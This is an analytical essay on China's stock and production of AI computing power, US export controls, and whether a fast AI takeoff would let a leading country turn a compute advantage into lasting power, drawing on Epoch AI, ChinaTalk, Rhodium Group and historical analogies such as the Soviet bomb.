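The October 2022 date for software and models is a proxy, taken from when the United States first restricted Nvidia's best AI chips. Versions with slower links between chips, which also run CUDA, stayed legal for another year, including the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. The January 2024 date comes from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which identifies Spark 3.5, from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

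In hardware, a first working product usually comes years before useful quantities. SMIC's first known 7 nm-class chip appeared in 2022, but the company couldn't make large AI dies in quantity until about the end of 2025. For EUV machines, that gap could exceed 12 years. For HBM, only months separate trial runs from planned sales, because CXMT is starting production while most of its output still fails.

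Most of these recoveries also relied on a foreign product from one step earlier in the supply chain. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, Huawei built the Ascend 910C with Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, and SMIC makes its dies on ASML's machines. China could therefore recover in models before chips, and in chips before chipmaking machines. The builders of the EUV prototype had fewer foreign products to rely on, although they used parts from older ASML machines.

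Engineers can learn from their experiments much faster in model training than in chipmaking or lithography. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took about 54 days, so a laboratory can test several large ideas in a year. SMIC may wait six months to see how a change affects a finished wafer. ASML took nine years to get from its first full EUV prototype to commercial use.

The gap between when foreign and Chinese companies reached the same milestone is a better measure than the time since a cutoff, which can be misleading because China had often started work earlier. SMIC's 7 nm-class phone chips came five years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips. Epoch AI expects the first Huawei chip that comes close to Nvidia's B200 to be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four years after the B200. CXMT is on course to mass-produce HBM3E about three years after SK Hynix did.

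### Adding up China's computing power

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk counted the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by every route. The total was about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with roughly 20 million for the world's leading AI chips.

| Source of computing power | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2.3% |
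| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1,161,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 203,000 | 1,364,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,816,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 14.2% |

The running total explains the much lower share in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It counts Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought legally, but not smuggled or rented chips. That is close to the second row of the table.

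The 14 percent share is a better guide to what Chinese laboratories could do in early 2026, and the 9 percent share to what they could still do if Washington ended their rentals, which it began trying to do in November. Dozens of companies divide each pool among themselves, so neither works as a single machine. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, nearly twice as much as all Chinese companies own and rent together.

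ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. Adding up the four sources' lower limits, and then their upper limits, gives almost exactly the same range. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips with Epoch AI's higher one would raise the central estimate to about 3.1 million.

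ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked from demand and arrived at 2.8 million as well:

1. Running models for users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. If the chips that do this are busy 55 percent of the time, the work takes about 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. If only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

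The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the 20 percent in the last step to 10 percent gives 5.6 million, and changing it to 30 percent gives 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. On these assumptions, only about 271,000 H100e would be working at an average moment, including 34,000 in training, and dividing that total by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million.

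A reader of the first article pointed to a more independent check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak is 0.989 petaflops, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only half as many H100s.

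### How output can rise while the share falls

China's share of computing power depends on how fast it grows relative to everyone else:

new share = old share × China's growth factor ÷ the world's growth factor

Epoch AI says that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by China has fallen over time. Chinese companies kept adding chips, but American companies added more. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025.

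The same could happen to Huawei's output, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM in 2028, it would make just under 1 million H100 equivalents, about a tenth more than in 2026, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, more than four times as many. Huawei's output would therefore fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The actual drop in this percentage should be smaller, since the 2028 figure leaves out chips without HBM, which provide over 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

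Nvidia's chips also improve quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of its best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years. These rates translate a lag in years into a ratio. For a company 3.5 years behind,

arithmetic: 2^(3.5 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 5.5
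memory bandwidth: 2^(3.5 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 2.1

Nvidia's B300 has 4.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic rate of the Ascend 950DT and twice its bandwidth, so the estimate of a three-to-four-year lag fits both measures. If the lag and these growth rates held steady, the ratios would stay the same, but the absolute gaps would keep widening.

Until 2025, Chinese chips were catching up. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. They also found that Chinese chips' memory bandwidth had grown by 24 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for other chips. They thought China might match Western bandwidth in the next generation if these rates continued, but warned that the HBM controls could prevent it.

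Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory bandwidth is growing from 2.5 times (the B200 against the 910C) to 5.5 times (Rubin against the 950DT). The 910C, which brought China closest to Nvidia, relied on foreign parts. Huawei's progress up to 2025 therefore made Chinese factories look more capable than they were, and the gap widened again once Huawei had to depend on them.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI bases its forecast for Huawei on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, because other Chinese designers will compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. The forecast puts Huawei's output of computing power at or below about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

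Memory supply becomes a smaller part of the problem over those two years.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The third row is the product of the first two, so logarithms show how much each contributes to the gap. Memory supply accounts for 81 percent of the gap in 2026 (ln 73 ÷ ln 197) and 52 percent in 2028 (ln 11 ÷ ln 99). Its share falls because CXMT is expanding while Nvidia is moving to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

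By 2028, extra memory will therefore be worth much less to Huawei than to Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, its output would rise to only 11 percent of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which it considers implausible. Huawei could put less memory on each chip and make more chips, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC might become the bottleneck again.

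Epoch AI's rough, optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 3 to 4.5 million chips if each equals about four H100s, as Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia would produce about seven times as much computing power even if its output stopped growing in 2028. Another estimate puts Chinese memory production at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower Huawei's output to roughly 8 to 13 million H100e.

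Several developments could make these forecasts wrong. Huawei might keep making chips without HBM, although its published plans include none after the 950PR. If it made 750,000 chips without HBM in 2028, each with the arithmetic rate of the Ascend 960, its output would rise from 1 percent of Nvidia's to about 1.8 percent. New model designs that need less memory bandwidth would make such chips more useful, but those designs would also help Nvidia's customers.

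How much memory Nvidia puts on each chip matters more. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip of 2028, will have 256 GB. Nvidia first planned about a terabyte and has since considered as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. With a terabyte on each chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead in 2028 would be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

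A war or an earthquake that stopped production in Taiwan would change the forecast far more. China could also raise its memory yields faster than expected, or Huawei's software could improve enough to get much more out of each chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up through a combination of such advances but is unlikely to do so by 2030.

US policy could change China's total computing power faster than any of these, because foreign chips already exist in large numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two possible US policies. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through big American cloud companies. In the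 other, it stops unregulated rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the projected ratio of US computing power to the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2030 under each policy.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 17× | 5× |

The two policies already lead to different gaps in 2027, 7 times with deals and 12 times with strict enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks a policy between the two is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

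### Whether the controls slow China or speed it up

Critics argue that the controls created the rivals they were supposed to hold back. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu also says US restrictions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, as *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reports. Both men have an interest in making this argument, but it is sound within limits, since sales that Nvidia loses can bring Chinese companies revenue and experience.

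The threat of controls can have this effect even where none apply. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese buyers of ordinary chips switching to domestic suppliers partly as a hedge against future restrictions. Lost sales may also leave American companies with less to spend on research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China, a scenario that goes far beyond current policy. Long estimates that Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion of those sales, and that companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan would gain most of the rest.

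Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. It set up its main chip fund in 2014, and in 2026 it blocked most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. China's expansion in ordinary chips, which foreign suppliers could still sell there freely, supports this argument. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity in these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world's total. If Beijing would have pushed domestic AI chips just as hard without them, the main effect of the controls is to deny it the machines and memory it can't yet make.

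Part of the disagreement over the export controls is about what to measure. Critics usually point to Chinese companies' share of their home market, while defenders point to China's total computing power. Controls can increase that market share while reducing total computing power.

The controls have very probably reduced China's computing power in the short run. Nobody can observe what China would have done without them, but a rough calculation for 2026 supports this. Assume that Huawei would have made no Ascends this year without the controls, which greatly overstates their effect, since Huawei already had an Ascend chip in 2019. Even then, the controls would leave China with less new computing power if its companies would otherwise have bought more than 3.8 percent of Nvidia's output. They would almost certainly have bought much more, given that three of them have just ordered over 3 million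 of a much weaker Nvidia card. The calculation doesn't show whether the controls will leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2035.

Economists have compared Chinese companies affected by US controls with similar ones that were not. The most consistent finding is that companies on the Entity List shrink. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers 149 listed companies between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing reduced their revenue by 58 percent, their workforce by 33 percent and their assets by 36 percent. The losses grew over five years. The companies remained solvent, but the study includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years, so it could not detect bankruptcies. It also could not show whether listed firms had moved business to new companies that were not on the list.

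The effect on research is much less clear. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that being put on the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges. But *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that companies on the Entity List filed fewer patents and that patent quality fell. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the entire decline. Companies that already had many patents were less affected.

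*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) may explain some of the contradictory results. Many studies measure research spending as a share of a company's assets or sales. Hayakawa and Yang found that research spending did not change significantly after listing, while assets fell. If a company keeps its research budget constant and its assets fall by 36 percent, the ratio of research spending to assets rises by 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64). *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity by 16.58 percent, with little or negative effect on innovation output. A 14 percent fall in the denominator would be enough to produce that increase.

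Huawei was an exception to this pattern, raising its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022 even as sanctions hurt its sales. Few listed companies have its resources, and Beijing's help is selective. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms under the strictest restrictions received more subsidies, while those more likely to get licences built up their inventories.

Controls seem to help domestic suppliers most. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with military uses. The government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, which let the researchers compare companies that had imported controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group raised research spending by 49 percent and patent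 applications by 41 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related patent applications more than quadrupled, though from a low base. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones.

This fits the pattern in chipmaking equipment, where Chinese toolmakers have quickly gained market share in everything except lithography. But a patent is far from being a product that can replace an import. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so foreign substitutes did not make up the shortfall. The patent data can't show how much of it Chinese products made up.

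*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the countries whose papers contain them and suggests that restricting access to American science may not impede Chinese innovation. This finding has a similar limitation, because China's main problem in lithography and HBM is a lack of reliable machines and experienced suppliers, which published science can't provide.

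None of these studies measures the effect of the October 2022 chip controls or how long a company takes to catch up with the leader, which leaves two ways to read Rhodium Group's scenarios. If strict enforcement makes China's chip production grow quickly, the right comparison is between deals with slow growth and strict enforcement with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is 5 times in both cases, so the United States would have gained only a larger lead in the years before. If Chinese production would grow at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement makes the 2030 gap between 1.7 and 3.4 times as large. The second reading is probably closer to the truth for 2030, because even if controls do spur Chinese suppliers, new hardware has usually taken years to get from a first product to volume production.

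## Whether rebuilding can limit an AI leader's advantage

China's growing chip industry could limit an American lead in AI if AI advances gradually through the 2030s. It would come too late if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in only a few months, starting in the next few years. Researchers call this transition a "takeoff". In a takeoff that fast, China would have to rely on the chips it had at the start and on whatever slowed the leader in turning better AI into power.

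### The Soviet bomb and Soviet computers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). A team at the RAND research institute, cited by Time, found that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any country's in 1939 and 1940. The German invasion in June 1941 halted the research, and Stalin authorised new work in September 1942, according to Physics Today.

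Spies in the American project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet research, couldn't tell his colleagues about them, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Soviet leaders felt little urgency until the Americans had a working bomb. They then put enormous resources into the project, including the labour of hundreds of thousands of prisoners in uranium mines and elsewhere, according to Kirkus Reviews' account of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

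The stolen information seems to have saved the Soviet Union less time than one might expect. The Nuclear Museum dates the first Soviet chain reaction to 25 December 1946, four years after the first American one. The Soviet Union then took 32 months to produce a bomb, compared with 31 for the United States. A country devastated by war might have taken longer without its spies, but even with them it had to find its own uranium and make its own plutonium. According to The New York Review of Books, a reactor like the American one would have needed far more uranium than Soviet scientists could obtain early in the project.

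The Soviet Union did much worse in computing, where Western governments restricted exports throughout the Cold War. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The copies were therefore out of date when they left the factory, a problem that did not arise with the bomb because a 1945 design still worked in 1949. According to CNAS (2019), the Soviets never matched America's technological superiority, but the same may not be true of China.

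For a country trying to catch up, AI chips are more like computers than bombs, because it needs millions of them and the standard keeps rising. Even if China could make perfect copies of Nvidia's H100 today, each would do 8-bit arithmetic only about a ninth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. But the supply of memory limits Chinese AI chips much as the supply of uranium limited the early Soviet bomb project, and a state can put money and labour into easing that kind of shortage. China also has advantages that Soviet computer makers lacked, including a huge civilian market, engineers who have worked for the world's leading chipmakers, and access to most foreign chipmaking tools.

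AI models are more like the atomic bomb than chips are, because a fairly small team can build a model once it knows that a method works. Published papers now provide much of the kind of information that Soviet spies stole. This may be part of why China trails the US by months in models but by years in chips.

### Why weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, criticise scholars of internal balancing for assuming that a state determined to copy a rival's weapons will succeed. They argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can easily acquire the necessary industrial base and the inventor's know-how spreads quickly. In their view, both conditions held around 1900 but no longer do, because weapons have become so much more complex.

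Gilli and Gilli mainly compare battleships with stealth fighters. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from American military servers, including designs for stealth aircraft, and it spent about $22 billion on developing jet engines between 2010 and 2015. Twenty years after the programme began, Gilli and Gilli judged the resulting J-20 still inferior to the American F-22.

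A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts. Engineers find most of these problems by testing, and much of what they learn never reaches a blueprint. The United States discovered this when it tried to remake Fogbank, a material it had used in its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records existed and almost all the experts had left, so the work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

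Stolen plans are also useless without the right tools. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviets solved the problem by illegally buying machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba. SMIC similarly depends on ASML's machines.

Lithography fits the theory best. ASML and its suppliers learned over decades how to make EUV machines reliable, and the former ASML employees on China's prototype team can pass on some of the knowledge that isn't in the plans. But in an interview (Gady 2019), Andrea Gilli points out that this kind of knowledge is spread over a great many people, so no single engineer can take all of it with them.

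Memory and logic dies fit less well because they are ordinary commercial products, and China can buy most of the equipment to make them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports the emphasis on complexity with the example of solar cells. China dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, but not of the similar machines for making chips. CSIS attributes the difference mainly to the greater complexity of chipmaking equipment, not to export controls.

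Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, is more optimistic about latecomers. In *The logic of China's rise*, he attributes four decades of Chinese growth to the advantages of starting late, combined with a capable state and market forces. His argument is about a whole economy, which can grow quickly by copying what is easy to copy, so it doesn't contradict Gilli and Gilli on the hardest products.

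Their assessment of Chinese weapons is also seven years old. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* argues that China has since caught up with the West, and opens with a Pakistani officer's account of aircraft shot down in fighting with India. Even if that is right, China caught up about 20 years after the F-22 entered service, and for a rival facing an AI takeoff, a delay that long could be as bad as never catching up.

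### The argument from a fast takeoff

The case against internal balancing in AI has four steps:

1. Computing power determines how fast a country's AI improves.
2. A country that loses access to advanced chips needs years to replace them.
3. A fast takeoff lasts only months.
4. So the computing power each side has when the takeoff begins decides who leads at the end.

The conclusion that the leader also gains lasting power over its rival depends on the further assumption that better AI quickly turns into economic and military strength.

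Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to make. He predicted a "bipolar" world, with powerful AI on both sides, if China could get that many chips, and a "unipolar" one, at least for a time, if it couldn't. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls too.

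China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. This exceeds the number that Amodei associated with a bipolar world, but that world has not emerged. Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each, whereas dozens of Chinese companies share China's total.

The AI Futures Project defended its scenario for the next few years in *Why America Wins* (2025). It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and expected little change through 2027. It placed the critical period in 2027 and 2028, before Chinese factories can catch up. In the scenario, China still stays within three to six months of the leader by pooling two-thirds of its chips in one national project, while American companies keep theirs separate. The Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's computing power, compared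 with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American one.

Pooling chips would help China less under the 2026 figures. Pooling two-thirds of the 1.8 million Chinese-owned H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips, would provide 1.2 million. Google alone owns roughly four times that number, though it uses them for many things besides its best models. A national project would also have to combine Nvidia chips with several incompatible Chinese designs and take chips from companies that need them to serve customers.

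### Computing power and the pace of progress

China has many talented researchers, and the better methods they develop can make up for missing chips. The AI Futures Project responds that a chip shortage also limits research, because researchers need chips to test ideas. In its model, AI systems increase the number of researchers a thousandfold, and each is as productive as the best humans, but progress speeds up only 25-fold. It argues that even a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in human talent would therefore make little difference.

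That dismissal is too quick. If the speed of progress depends on a fixed power of the number of researchers, the power is

ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47

so four times as many researchers would make progress 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. If each additional researcher adds less than the one before in proportional terms, the first fourfold increase is worth even more. Human talent could therefore help China considerably before a takeoff. It would matter much less once AI systems did most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips.

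Efficient methods also spread, as DeepSeek's did, but this helps both countries and doesn't reduce the American lead in chips. Amodei argues that laboratories spend any savings on training smarter models, so a cheaper method doesn't reduce the number of chips they want. The AI Futures Project adds that methods leak constantly through papers, job changes and the models themselves, which makes it hard for either country to keep a lead in methods.

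China has done better since early 2025 than one might have expected. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk's Schneider, Amodei said that DeepSeek's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on getting chips on a much larger scale. Chinese models still trail by only months. But China has also acquired many more chips, and it could trail by only months and still have a large shortage of computing power.

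### The months a follower loses

A close follower can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Windows Central, calls DeepSeek a "fast follower". Following closely may be enough for China in ordinary times, because a model six months behind the best can do most of the same jobs.

A takeoff would make the same delay more costly:

gap in ordinary progress = lag × speed-up

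If AI progress sped up 25-fold, a leader six months ahead would make 12.5 years of ordinary progress before the follower's own acceleration began. If progress only doubled in speed, the leader would make one year's worth. Leaks would also lose much of their value at the 25-fold rate. If a method took three months to reach China, the leader would have made more than six years of ordinary progress by the time it arrived.

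Stealing a finished model would remove the lag at once. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes such thefts, but China never fully closes the gap because it still needs chips to run the stolen models. Like the stolen bomb design, a stolen model would spare China the research but not the production. China would have the same AI researchers as the United States but could run fewer copies of them.

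The claim that rebuilding takes years is the best-supported part of the argument. Forecasts for memory, denser logic and EUV machines range from about 2027 to the late 2030s. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for at least the rest of the decade, though it could still train frontier models at a higher cost. Jensen Huang disagreed at the time, saying China was "right behind us".

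China can also import or rent chips. Beijing could admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong much faster than it could build a factory, and Washington could cut off access to rented chips within months. The number of chips China can use when a takeoff begins therefore depends on recent decisions by both governments as well as on Chinese industry.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a takeoff will last only months. At 25 times the normal speed, a decade of progress would take about five months, but nobody has seen AI research accelerate that much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate its own research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended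 tasks. When they had AI agents try to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Their test measures what AI could do at one moment, and they plan to repeat it as models improve. A fast takeoff would begin only after AI became good at research, so failures before then are weak evidence of how long it would last. *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, is more dismissive. It traces the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and calls the idea's influence on the current debate a scandal. But an idea's origin is a poor reason to reject it, and both sides would learn more from evidence about whether AI is speeding up research.

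### How fast a lead becomes power

Even if a laboratory makes a sudden advance in AI, companies, armies and governments still have to put it to use. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a new drug would still need clinical trials even if AI designed it in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

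Slow adoption of AI gives a follower time to catch up. If a new capability takes ten years to spread through the leader's economy, a rival that acquires it a year later loses only part of the benefit. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would let other countries use advances they didn't make.

This objection is strong for hospitals but weaker for uses that need few people's cooperation. A laboratory can start using a better model in its own research the same day. A cyberattack or a secret weapons programme doesn't depend on millions of workers changing their habits. These uses also worry Amodei most, since the stated aim is to prevent China from gaining military dominance.

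Military dominance would be hard for either side to achieve, however. The first Soviet bombs limited what the United States could do with a much larger arsenal, and China already has nuclear weapons that don't depend on AI chips. Even with a better model, a leader in AI would have to find a way to neutralise those weapons, then build and deploy it before China responded. That might be possible after a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities.

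If adoption is what matters, China may be better placed than its stock of chips suggests. Amodei worries that if China matched the US in AI, it could take the lead because it could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and has a larger industrial base. The same strengths would help it make good use of slightly worse AI.

Other critics reject the choice between American and Chinese dominance. In response to Amodei's essay, 404 Media wrote that a US and a Chinese "AI dystopia" are not the only options. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It worries most about AI that humans can't control, and would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on how to develop AI. It addresses its case for strict export controls to people who care more about the race.

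### The same build-up on two timelines

Suppose one takeoff runs through the first half of 2028, another runs from 2030 to 2040, and China adds chips at the same rate in both.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, provides a starting point. It expects AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. China's share rises from about 11 percent to 15, which means that its capacity grows about 7 percent a year faster than the rest of the world's. But Chinese chips do less work per watt, so in H100-equivalents China had only about 5 percent in 2026. The rest of the world therefore had 19 times as much computing power, and the ratio in later years is

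ratio = 19 ÷ 1.07^(years since 2026)

if the difference in efficiency stays the same. The forecast may be too favourable to China, whose share of the computing power that companies own has been falling by Epoch AI's count. The table therefore includes a case in which the rest of the world pulls away by 7 percent a year, and another in which China's rebuilding goes extremely well. Each number shows how many times as much computing power the rest of the world has.

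| Whose stock grows faster | Fast takeoff begins (start of 2028) | Fast takeoff ends (mid-2028) | Slow takeoff begins (start of 2030) | Slow takeoff ends (start of 2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the world's, by 7% a year | 22 | 23 | 25 | 49 |
| China's, by 7% a year | 17 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| China's, by 20% a year | 13 | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |

China's best case is less than twice as good as its worst at the end of the fast takeoff, but 33 times as good at the end of the slow one. Chinese factories can do almost nothing during the fast takeoff because an Ascend 910C takes about eight months to make. A wafer that SMIC starts on the first day would become a finished chip two months after the takeoff ended.

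Pooling chips in one project would help China more in 2028 than extra factories would. In the middle row, the rest of the world has 16 times as much computing power as China in mid-2028. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one project and the leading American project had 20 percent of the world's total, the American project would have only about five times as much computing power as the Chinese one, and 2.5 times as much by 2040. Smuggled and rented chips, which the starting figure leaves out, would narrow the gap further if China kept access to them.

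During the slow takeoff, China would have time to see what the leader did and respond. If the forecasts are right, Chinese DUV and EUV machines would both be making advanced chips on a large scale before the takeoff ended. A six-month lag would be a twentieth of the slow takeoff's length, but as long as the entire takeoff in 2028.

The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion in an argument it calls *Why America Wins*. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the takeoff comes in the 2030s, partly because China can build power plants faster, which matters more once chips are plentiful. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them well and extends them to key equipment and parts. Enforcement could therefore determine whether China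 catches up early or late in that decade.

The choice of controls also depends on the timeline. Controls on finished chips matter most for a takeoff in 2028, because China could use the chips immediately, while controls on chipmaking machines matter more for a takeoff in the 2030s. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip sold in 2028 would have about a thirtieth of the speed of a new Nvidia chip in 2035, but a lithography machine sold in 2028 could still be printing wafers. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that SMIC and Huawei are still acquiring immersion DUV machines.

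Neither government is acting as if it expects a takeoff in 2028. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, a phrase that *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) treats as one of many misleading metaphors for AI. Yet his administration licensed H200s for sale to China. Beijing then left as many as 600,000 of them in Hong Kong, enough to increase the computing power in Chinese hands by about a third. Leaving them there makes sense if China has until the late 2030s to build its own industry, but Beijing probably should have taken the chips if it has only two years.
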